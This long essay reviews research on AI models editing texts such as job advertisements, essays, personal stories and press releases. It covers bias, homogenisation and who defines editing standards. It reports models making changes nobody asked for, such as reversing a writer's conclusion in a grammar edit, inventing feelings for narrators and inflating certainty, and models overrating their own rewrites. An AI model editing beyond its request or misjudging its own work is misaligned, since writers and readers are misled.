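A newer audit, Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), varied the advertisement's wording. Six small models acted as recruiters and rated how well a job suited a candidate on a ten-point scale. Women averaged 6.72 for advertisements with agentic wording, such as "competitive", and 7.53 for those with communal wording. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant.

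If this holds more widely, rewording an advertisement could change which candidates a recruitment system recommends, even if human applicants hardly notice the new wording. However, the agentic advertisements were for jobs such as regional director, and the communal ones were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The gap remained when the researchers hid the job titles, but the descriptions may still have revealed the kind of work, so the models may have been reacting partly to the job.

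For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared advertisements with the same job titles. When the text included phrases welcoming under-represented groups, the models gave white candidates an average score of 7.16 and identically qualified Black, Hispanic and Asian American candidates average scores between 8.26 and 8.45. An employer who adds such phrases to encourage applicants may not intend them to affect how software ranks candidates.

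The same models showed almost no gender effect when they played job seekers. When playing women, they rated their interest in the agentic jobs at 8.35 and in the communal jobs at 8.47. An assistant that tested its edits on simulated women applicants would therefore probably learn little about real ones.

Some developers now train models to rewrite job descriptions. The method in *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) rewards a model when its rewrite leads a recommendation engine to match the job with a more diverse set of candidates. This gives the model a definite target and may help on platforms that use such an engine, but the engine's response is another proxy. Unless the developers also check for accuracy, the model could learn wording that produces more diverse matches but describes the job less accurately.

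### Models as judges of neutrality

Since expert editors are scarce, researchers increasingly use models to grade texts as well as to write them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek to grade 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, and xAI's model, Grok, writes all of it. The four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

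All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok's ratings of the two differed only slightly. Overall, 39% of ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% for Wikipedia indicated bias, more often in the politician's favour than against. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia's were somewhat more favourable to those from parties that support equality for LGBT people. The politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

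The four judges disagreed widely about how much bias the articles contained. Claude rated 25% of them neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, although their ratings were usually within one point of each other. The comparison between the encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of either one's neutrality.

Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judgements, so even the comparison should be treated with caution. Johnson and colleagues note that nearly all commercial language models learn from Wikipedia. All four judges may therefore have learned to rate its style as neutral, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent readers. Grokipedia's articles also tend to be longer, which gives a judge more chances to find a biased sentence.

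The prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy, so the researchers repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. Vlahos and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the definition did not unfairly favour Wikipedia. But it also means the definition had little influence on the judges, much as Wikipedia's policy had little influence on accuracy in the detection experiment. The models' default standard of neutrality may already have matched Wikipedia's, or the models may have applied their own defaults regardless of the prompt.

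If an employer has a second model check 400 rewritten advertisements, a model as strict as Claude was here might reject most of them, while one as lenient as DeepSeek might pass nearly all. Having a model grade its own edits is no safer, since *Can AI Debias the News?* found that models overestimated how well their rewrites of news articles worked on readers. The employer could find out how far to trust the checking model by having a few recruiters and hiring managers rate a sample of the same advertisements.

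## What else changes when a model edits a text

Collateral edits are changes that a standard didn't call for. They range from moving a comma to removing a duty from the text, and the precision scores for edited Wikipedia passages count both much the same way. Checking whether an edit changed the text's claims, stance or voice helps in judging how much harm it does.

### Claims, stance and voice

When an assistant edits the engineer's sentence for tone and changes "lead a young team" to "join a friendly team", it deletes a duty and adds a promise. Both edits change what the sentence claims, because someone could check them against the actual job and find them false. The promise may cause more trouble than the deletion, since an applicant could take the job because of it.

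A change of stance keeps the topic but alters the text's position on it, or how firmly the text states that position. If "will lead" becomes "may have the chance to lead" in a job advertisement, the text still mentions leadership but no longer commits the employer to offering it. Turning an essay against self-driving cars into a balanced discussion also changes its stance.

Voice is whatever makes a text sound like its writer, such as word choice, rhythm and the use of "I". A hiring manager might write "You'll run the team, and you'll pick up the phone when customers call." A model might change this to "You will oversee the team and respond to customer enquiries by telephone." The new version describes the same job but gives applicants less sense of what the manager would be like to work for.

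These kinds of change overlap. "May have the chance to lead" is both a weaker commitment and a different description of the job. They are still worth separating because they need different checks. Anyone who knows the job can check the claims, but only the writer can say whether the text still expresses their opinion.

### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for such changes in two studies of essays. In one, 100 native English speakers in the United States answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

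Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model lightly, for example to find arguments or get comments on a draft. The other 27 had it write much of the essay. A second model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for the idea, against it or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control group had written neutral essays, about 68% of the heavy users would have.

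Participants were randomly assigned to have access to the model or not, but those with access chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written neutral essays without it. In one transcript, the essay's balance came from the user, a heavy user of the model who asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness.

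A randomised comparison would be between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users wrote neutral essays exactly as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

Compared with the control group, heavy users also rated their own essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. The same self-selection problem applies here, though essays written largely by a model are unlikely to sound like the participants anyway.

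### Essays revised by a model

The other study is closer to the employer's case because the models revised existing texts. *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) collected essays for or against self-driving cars from 86 people, most of them university students, who each revised their first draft after personal feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the writers' own. They date the essays to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the writers' revisions show what people did without its help.

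One of their measures used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar content generally get similar lists. The researchers treated each list as a position in space and measured how far an essay moved between draft and revision. The writers' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

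The researchers also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P(w) be word w's share of the draft, Q(w) its share of the revision, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)].

The result is 0 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. For "will lead a team" and "will join a team", the three shared words add nothing, while "lead" and "join" add one-eighth each, giving 0.25. Changing "lead" to "manage" would also give 0.25, even though only "join" changes the job.

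The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5 mini's scores were nearly three times the writers'.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested what they call "minimal edits" with the prompt "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." The models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The writers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A model could replace every sentence and still follow that prompt, so these figures are poor evidence that models ignore requests to change little.

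The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", was narrower. Without the expert feedback, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by only about 0.04 and 0.05 on the embedding measure, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrites. On a second embedding measure, adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift from these two models' grammar edits. The feedback also covered things like the order of ideas, so it gave the models reasons to go beyond the narrow instruction. An employer who attaches general complaints about an advertisement to a request for a small fix could likewise get larger changes than they asked for. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) suggests a related reason why models overcorrect grammar: the usual prompts state a goal without saying which edits are allowed.

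Some grammar edits changed far more than grammar. One writer argued that the "perks" of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

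Another writer ended by calling self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help". The writer's own revision added a warning about hackers and cut a paragraph about disabled passengers, but kept that conclusion. GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version concluded that the cars "present serious trade-offs". Its grammar version kept the word "hindrance" but limited the judgment to "the near term" and recommended further testing. The writer's revision also changed the essay's content, but the writer chose those changes.

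Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count. They also found that model-written peer reviews apply different criteria to research. Those reviews were written from scratch, so this finding doesn't show how often editing changes a conclusion.

### Personal stories

Voice matters more in a personal story than in an argument about cars. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) used 300 first-person narratives, averaging 244 words, from sources including oral histories and Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

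Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, word length and variety of vocabulary. The table shows how much these features changed on average, in standard deviations, regardless of direction. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
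| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed them in the same direction as one another on each of the 13 features. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. One narrator's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much calmer.

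The rewrites also used fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract nouns, such as "realization". Such changes can affect content as well as voice. If a manager writes that a job includes night shifts because the hospital never closes, an edit that removes "because" may also remove the explanation.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. It helped most with some of the things models tend to add, cutting the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%. It protected first-person pronouns and common function words such as "the" much less, cutting those effects by only 10–15%. Contractions were an exception and returned to roughly their original level. Van Nuenen infers that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

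The instruction to preserve the narrator's voice could also backfire. One narrator, who had messaged a troubled stranger online, wrote that they loved keeping other people happy. Claude changed this to a "deep, almost instinctive need" and added "Something inside me shifted." Both edits introduced new claims about a real person's feelings that only the narrator could check.

Many of the other changes were arguably within the request, since a person who asks a model to "improve" a story can expect different punctuation. Van Nuenen did not test whether readers notice the changes. The effect on contractions was large for transcribed speech but slight for written recollections that were already formal. Job advertisements are usually formal, so editing may remove less of their voice than it did from these stories.

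### Whether writers can restore their own style

An employer might send the 400 rewritten advertisements back to the hiring managers and ask them to make the text sound like themselves again. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, an online study whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. They analysed data from 81 participants, who chose kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants completed some tasks alone. For the others, they listed the details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it for at least two minutes.

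The researchers measured style with embeddings trained to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts about 0.55 standard deviations toward the participants' own style and 0.41 away from the model's. The edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to what the participants wrote alone.

On average, the participants rated the edited texts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written themselves. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the embedding measure. The participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or the measure may pick up habits that people don't regard as part of their own style.

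The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the participants. Their unaided writing and their edited drafts were for different tasks, so a person's wedding vows might be compared with the same person's apology letter. An edited draft will also resemble model writing if its editor keeps most of the sentences. Still, the study shows that a quick edit won't remove everything the model contributed, and that the editor may be content with what remains.

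Participants also reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts, even though they had supplied the details. A manager who gets an advertisement back would therefore need to check it for false claims as well as unfamiliar phrases. It would probably be easier to start from the manager's original and change only what the standard requires.

### Distance, model size and satisfaction

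A fair objection to this research is that a large distance between embeddings is not the same as a change of meaning. Van Nuenen used the same embedding model as Abdulhai and colleagues, found average similarities between 0.84 and 0.90 for the rewritten stories, and concluded that their meaning had survived. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2(1 − s)), so a similarity of 0.85 is a distance of about 0.55. The same result can therefore sound like faithful editing or a considerable shift, depending on which number a researcher reports. Neither number shows whether a particular duty or conclusion survived.

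This objection seriously weakens the claim that the distances in the essay study measure lost meaning. It doesn't affect the finding that conclusions were altered, because anyone can see that by reading the two versions. Other researchers have also measured changes of stance without embeddings. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models paraphrase single sentences and then asked another model which version expressed more certainty. Five models changed the certainty of between 37.5% and 64% of scientific findings. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A similar edit to a job advertisement would change "may involve travel" to "involves travel".

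Belem and colleagues checked their judge against 129 people. The judge matched the group's average judgment better than a typical individual did, although the people often disagreed with one another. Judging whole passages may be harder. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) found that models more often approved a changed qualifier when the surrounding prose had changed too.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested small models, but later work largely addresses that limitation. Van Nuenen's larger models still changed the stories considerably. Belem and colleagues compared small and large models on the harder task of rewriting scientific findings as news. The share of rewrites that changed certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but was about the same for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) and its smallest version (44.3%). *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*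 (2026) reports that three leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. An advertisement edited once should suffer much less, but a better model alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

Better instructions reduce unwanted changes but don't eliminate them. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, telling models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary changes. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of paraphrased findings with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average would look fine even though many individual sentences were still wrong.

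People may also like the result. After the study by Baumler and colleagues, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit a model's draft when writing something personal, while 20 would rather write without AI. If a writer reads a changed sentence and is happy to sign it, outsiders have little reason to complain about lost voice, since writers have long borrowed phrases from friends and editors.

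That defence depends on the writer having read and accepted the change. In a bulk job, the managers who wrote the advertisements may never see the new versions. Even if they see and like them, the claims may be false. A manager could be happy with "a friendly team" when the team's members barely speak, and then have to explain this to a new engineer.

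## How rewriting at scale can make institutional language uniform

A manager who finds "a friendly team" in one rewritten job advertisement can remove it. But if the phrase appears in 300 of the company's 400 advertisements, and in its competitors' too, applicants will find it harder to tell the jobs apart, even if every team really is friendly. This fall in variety among documents is called homogenisation, and nobody can detect it by reading a single advertisement.

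Homogenisation reduces the variety in a collection of texts, and it can happen without changing the average. If an assistant shortened the long sentences in a set of advertisements and lengthened the short ones, the average sentence length might stay the same while the variety shrank. An employer who compared only the averages before and after would miss the change. The average can also shift without any loss of variety. If the assistant made the average sentence in every advertisement three words shorter, the long-winded advertisements would still stand out as much as before.

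A house style also reduces variety, but on purpose. A university that prescribes "chair" instead of "chairman" has chosen one feature to standardise, and it can explain the rule to its staff and change it later. A model's default can affect features that nobody thought to list, and it reaches every institution that uses the model. Readers may not notice whether an institution chose its uniform language or a model's default produced it.

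### A simple model

Suppose that a text has some measurable feature x, such as its average sentence length, and that the model's default for this feature is d. Each rewrite moves the text a fraction a of the way toward the default:

x′ = (1 − a)x + ad

If the texts had an average of μ and a variance of σ², rewriting moves the average a fraction a of the way to the default d, so the new average is μ + a(d − μ). It also shrinks the gap between any two texts to 1 − a of its old size. Variance depends on squared gaps, so the new variance is (1 − a)²σ².

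If three advertisements have sentences averaging 14, 20 and 26 words, the default is 16 words, and a = 0.3, one rewrite changes those averages to 14.6, 18.8 and 23. The overall average falls only from 20 to 18.8, but the variance falls to 49% of the original. A second rewrite, perhaps by a recruitment agency that uses the same model, reduces it to 24% of the original. If the default were 20 words, the variance would fall just as much, but the overall average would stay the same.

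Real rewriting also adds random variation. If each pass adds variance s², the total variance never falls to zero. With a = 0.3, it eventually settles at about 2s². But this remaining variation comes from chance word choices, so applicants can't learn anything about the jobs from it.

The model is crude, because a text has thousands of features and a rewrite may change some of them a lot and leave others alone. Still, it shows how edits that look modest in each document can remove half of the variety in a collection.

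### Two hundred editors and one model

Suppose 200 employers each hire a human editor to make their advertisements inclusive. Some editors will cut too much and others too little. If they differ from the typical editor independently of one another, the average of all 200 will usually be off by only about 7% as much as a single editor is (1/√200). In practice, their differences cancel out only partly, because editors consult the same word lists and follow the same fashions. If all 200 employers use one model instead, any tendency it has to cut too much or too little will affect every advertisement, with no other editors to offset it.

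This matters most to the people who are badly served by a particular interpretation of a standard. An editor who thinks inclusion is only about gender may leave "young team" in a job advertisement, and a 55-year-old engineer who is put off by it can look at another employer's. If every employer's assistant misses the same problem, the engineer will see the phrase everywhere. Assistants might make no more bad edits than human editors, but the same applicants would be put off each time. Employers would also lose the chance to learn from one another, because they would have no differing interpretations of "inclusive" to compare.

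One advantage of uniformity is that a developer who learns of the blind spot can correct it for all 200 employers at once, whereas 200 editors would each need persuading. But someone has to notice the blind spot first, and that is harder when all the advertisements look alike.

Researchers call reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop, where the usual worry is that one disease could destroy the whole harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can do harm even when it works properly.

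In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those the other firm's evaluator makes, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, some algorithms are each firm's best choice whatever the other firm does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if they both kept their human evaluators.

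One condition is that ranking the candidates again leads to a better second hire, on average, than reusing the first ranking. For example, a committee that has hired its first choice and needs another person would do better on average to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the second name on its list. Two firms with the same algorithm never get that second opinion. The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival chose less accurately, because a better candidate is then more likely to be left.

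The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, it was about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Monoculture made no difference under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

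The theorem doesn't apply directly to rewriting, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of employers can print the same sentence. But the incentives are similar. Each employer sensibly picks the best editor it can get, and none bears the loss of variety when they all pick the same one. Employers also compete for applicants' attention, and a wording may lose its value as more of them use it, which seemed to happen with gender-neutral nouns in the Spanish experiment.

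### What rewriting does to variety

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity by combining five measures, including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically related words, and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting. The table shows the change under two of their prompts, calculated from the published variances.

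| Model and prompt | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, fix syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, fix syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, fix syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases. In the simple model, these falls correspond to values of a between about 0.09 and 0.3. Variance rose with Llama 3's grammar edits to the abstracts, so rewriting doesn't have to reduce variety. That increase and the 16% fall were the two changes that were not statistically significant on the study's main test.

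Some of the five measures depend on text length, so part of the fall may only mean that the rewrites were more alike in length. The three models are also old. Newer ones seem to have the same tendency, since all three that Van Nuenen tested on personal stories shifted the same features of style in the same direction. However, that study measured shifts more than variety.

Sourati and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in about 778,000 stories, abstracts and local news articles published since 2018. The variance of complexity fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it was already falling, but it then fell nearly three times as fast. In the stories and abstracts, a rise in text that a detector attributed to AI predicted later falls in variance. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment because much else changed after 2022,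 and because predicting a fall doesn't establish its cause.

The researchers deliberately chose only texts by individual authors, since style rules might already have reduced the variety in organisations' writing. The results therefore can't simply be applied to job advertisements.

### Whose style the texts move toward

The default that texts converge on also matters, because some writers start much closer to it than others. Sourati and colleagues also trained software to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then applied it to rewritten versions. Its predictions became less accurate for all six kinds of trait, and for age they were hardly better than chance. The errors also leaned in particular directions. After rewriting by GPT-3.5, the software more often misclassified speeches by Republican members of Congress as Democratic, and it more often predicted that authors were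 older or male.

The software may have lost some accuracy because its training data didn't include this style, so the drop doesn't show that the text had lost all information about its authors. The consistent lean is harder to dismiss. If a public body used one model to polish all its staff's writing, the results might sound more like one group of staff than the others, even though nobody had chosen that.

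Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions pull writing toward one culture's style. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed.

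The average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The researchers then compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones to see which group's writing had shifted toward the other's. Suggestions made Indian writing more similar to unassisted American writing (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) and had a smaller effect on how similar American writing was to unassisted Indian writing (0.12).

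Of the four tasks, the leave request is the closest to institutional prose. Software trained to tell Indian from American emails was right 82.9% of the time when the emails were written without suggestions and 60% when they were written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts for Indian and American writers.

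The content also changed. Unassisted descriptions of the festival of Diwali mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. These details were accurate but could describe many festivals. A job advertisement could become similarly generic if an assistant replaced the details of a particular ward or workshop with "a dynamic environment".

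Agarwal and colleagues tested the rise in similarity on 6,960 pairs of texts as if the pairs were independent, but the pairs came from only 118 people, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The study also examined suggestions made during writing, which a writer can ignore, and most participants ignored most of them. An assistant that rewrites a finished text gives the writer fewer chances to ignore its changes, so its effect could well be larger, but this experiment didn't test that.

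### How much institutional text models now write

The effect on institutional language depends on how much of it models write or modify. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated this share from the frequency of words that models favour. By the third quarter of 2024, models had written or substantially modified about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases, up from 3% in early 2023. The figure for corporate press releases was about 24% on the distribution service Newswire and 16.5% on its counterpart PR Newswire.

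Signs of a model's help were less common in job postings. They appeared in only 3–4% of LinkedIn postings overall, 5–10% of those from small firms, and up to 15% of those from some groups of small, young firms. The data end in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the current share is probably much higher.

Newer figures suggest that if growth did level off by 2024, as Liang and colleagues thought, the pause was temporary. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the share of PR Newswire releases containing AI-generated text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. The headline overstates the finding, because three-quarters of the flagged releases in the year's sample mixed human and AI text, and the median one was 52% AI-written. If that median is close to the average, models wrote roughly a quarter of all the text. Aerts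 wrote for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), which is based on a survey of nearly 1,000 people who work in communications and didn't depend on a detector, also suggests that AI use is common.

Estimates for the web as a whole vary more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of webpages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before, and was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports only one page in ten for July 2026. Chavda counted only pages in English, where AI text is more common, which should have raised the estimate. The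 gap therefore probably comes from how the two studies detected AI text and how much of it a page needed to be counted.

Readers usually can't tell which texts AI helped write. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI writing in 9.1% of recent articles, and hardly any of the articles the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

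Liang and colleagues measured adoption, but not whether it made texts more uniform. In the simple model with a = 0.3 and a default near the existing average, rewriting 15% of all job advertisements would reduce their variance by less than 8%, and rewriting 48% would reduce it by about 24%. If the default were far from the average, variety could rise for a while because the collection would contain two distinct styles.

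*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that nine in ten biomedical papers showed such signs by the end of 2025. Before 2023, papers from English-speaking countries used words typical of LLM writing far more often than papers from other countries did. By 2025, the two groups used them about equally often.

### Reviews that apply different criteria

Uniform wording would matter less if the judgments behind it stayed varied. Abdulhai and colleagues examined this in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. A detector classified 21% of the conference's 75,000 reviews as written by a model, although the conference forbids this. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as human-written and one classified as model-written, so differences in paper quality could not explain the results.

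According to the study's summary, the model-written reviews' scores were a full point higher on average. The results section gives averages of 4.43 for the model-written reviews and 4.13 for the human ones, a gap of only 0.3. The smaller figure is safer because the study reports the averages used to calculate it.

The difference in criteria was larger. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. Model-written reviews were 136% more likely to include comments on reproducibility and 84% more likely to include comments on whether a method would work at a larger scale. These may be good criteria, but if a fifth of reviews give them more weight, researchers will start writing papers to suit, and the conference's standard for good research will change without any discussion.

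Models generated these reviews rather than editing them, and the result depends on how accurately the detector sorted the reviews and another model, GPT-4o, labeled their criteria. Reviewers who break the rules by handing the job to a model may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as having less time or knowledge of the subject. The study shows a shift in the average reviewer's criteria but doesn't report whether model-written reviews vary less among themselves in the criteria they apply.

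### Whether institutional prose was already uniform

Job advertisements and press releases arguably had little variety to lose, since employers were using stock phrases such as "seeking a motivated individual" long before ChatGPT. The study by Sourati and colleagues gives this some support. Variance in its local news articles dropped after ChatGPT's release, but the amount of AI text did not predict the falls, and the researchers suggest that editorial standards may have protected the articles.

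The research abstracts, however, suggest that writing with an already uniform style can become more uniform. They follow strict conventions and were growing more alike before ChatGPT, yet most rewrites removed about a fifth of their remaining variance.

Another problem with the objection is that house styles reduce the variety within each institution but preserve, and may even increase, the variety between institutions. A hospital's job advertisements may all resemble one another and still sound quite different from a bank's. A default shared by the hospital and the bank reduces both kinds of variety, and an applicant choosing between employers relies on the differences between institutions.

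### When uniformity helps readers

Some uniformity is useful. If all 400 advertisements gave the salary, hours and location in the same order, applicants could compare them much faster. Fire notices also work better in familiar wording. A common style can also be fairer to writers. A manager who isn't a native English speaker may be glad that readers can no longer tell, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding authors' traits could reduce discrimination. Applicants don't need to know the age or politics of the person who wrote an advertisement.

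Applicants need to know how one job differs from another. Presenting the facts in a fixed order makes those differences easier to see, but describing jobs with the same adjectives makes them harder to see. Liang and colleagues warn that model-written postings could obscure the distinctions between roles and employers. They cite a 2024 study by Wiles and Horton, in which employers who had a model draft their job posts received more applications but were less likely to hire anyone. The posts may have become more attractive and less informative, though there are other possible explanations, and drafting a post is different from editing one.

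The benefits of uniformity therefore depend on which features an institution standardises. An employer can get useful uniformity from a template without also adopting a model's default tone.

### Whether prompts or several models can restore variety

If the uniformity comes from a shared default, employers could give their assistants different instructions. Sourati and colleagues tried twelve prompts, ranging from requests for plain language to requests for a formal style, and report that the loss of variety persisted across them. But none of the prompts asked the model to preserve the writer's style. In Van Nuenen's experiment, that instruction reduced the changes but didn't prevent them. Abdulhai and colleagues found that expert feedback on an essay reduced some of the common drift in general revisions but made grammar edits more intrusive.

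Information about the particular case also seems to help. In preliminary checks, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested Western examples by default but switched to Indian ones when the text included some Indian context. Similarly, an assistant that knows what happens on a hospital's night shift has specific details to use. In the participants' essays, however, the first celebrity suggested to an Indian writer never matched the one the writer finally chose, so the assistant often made its suggestion before the text had supplied the context it needed.

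Using several models helps only a little. In the simple model, if different texts go to models with different defaults, the new variance is (1 − a)²σ² plus a² times the variance of the defaults. With a = 0.3, a single model leaves 49% of the original variance. Mixing models would raise this only to 58%, even if their defaults varied as much as the original texts did. The real gain is probably smaller, because the three models in the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues all moved essays in much the same direction. Models disagree more when they judge whether a text is neutral, so a mixture might preserve some variety in which words they change. But that variety would depend on which company's model an employer had bought and would be unrelated to its jobs.

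Editing less has a much larger effect. Reducing *a* from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves 81% of the variance after one pass, with only one model and no effort to diversify its wording. An assistant that changes only the words the standard calls for will also preserve most of the differences between a hospital's advertisements and a bank's.

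## Who has the authority to define the standard

Even an assistant that edits lightly has to follow somebody's idea of which words should change. If an employer asks for "inclusive" job advertisements, that idea could come from the employer, the managers who wrote them, the applicants, the law or the company that trained the model. Most people would probably choose the employer, and their reasoning might go like this:

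1. The institution answers for its text.
2. Reasonable people disagree about what the standard requires.
3. A developer's model has no mandate to settle their disagreement.
4. So the assistant should apply the institution's conception of the standard.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that whoever is responsible for a text may choose among the reasonable ways to write it. This seems right for the 400 advertisements, because it would be odd if an employer had to take the blame for an advertisement but couldn't choose between "competitive" and "motivated".

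### Whether the premises hold

An employer can face complaints and lawsuits over its advertisements, and it should also be able to explain its choices. If a manager asks why "decisive" was cut, someone should know which rule required the change. An institution that keeps its standard secret, or won't say who wrote it, has a weaker claim to deference because nobody can hold it to account.

An institution that is responsible for a text has authority over its wording, but not over the facts. For example, an employer that finds "lead" too forceful can have the assistant write "supervise" instead, but it can't decide that an engineer with five subordinates supervises nobody.

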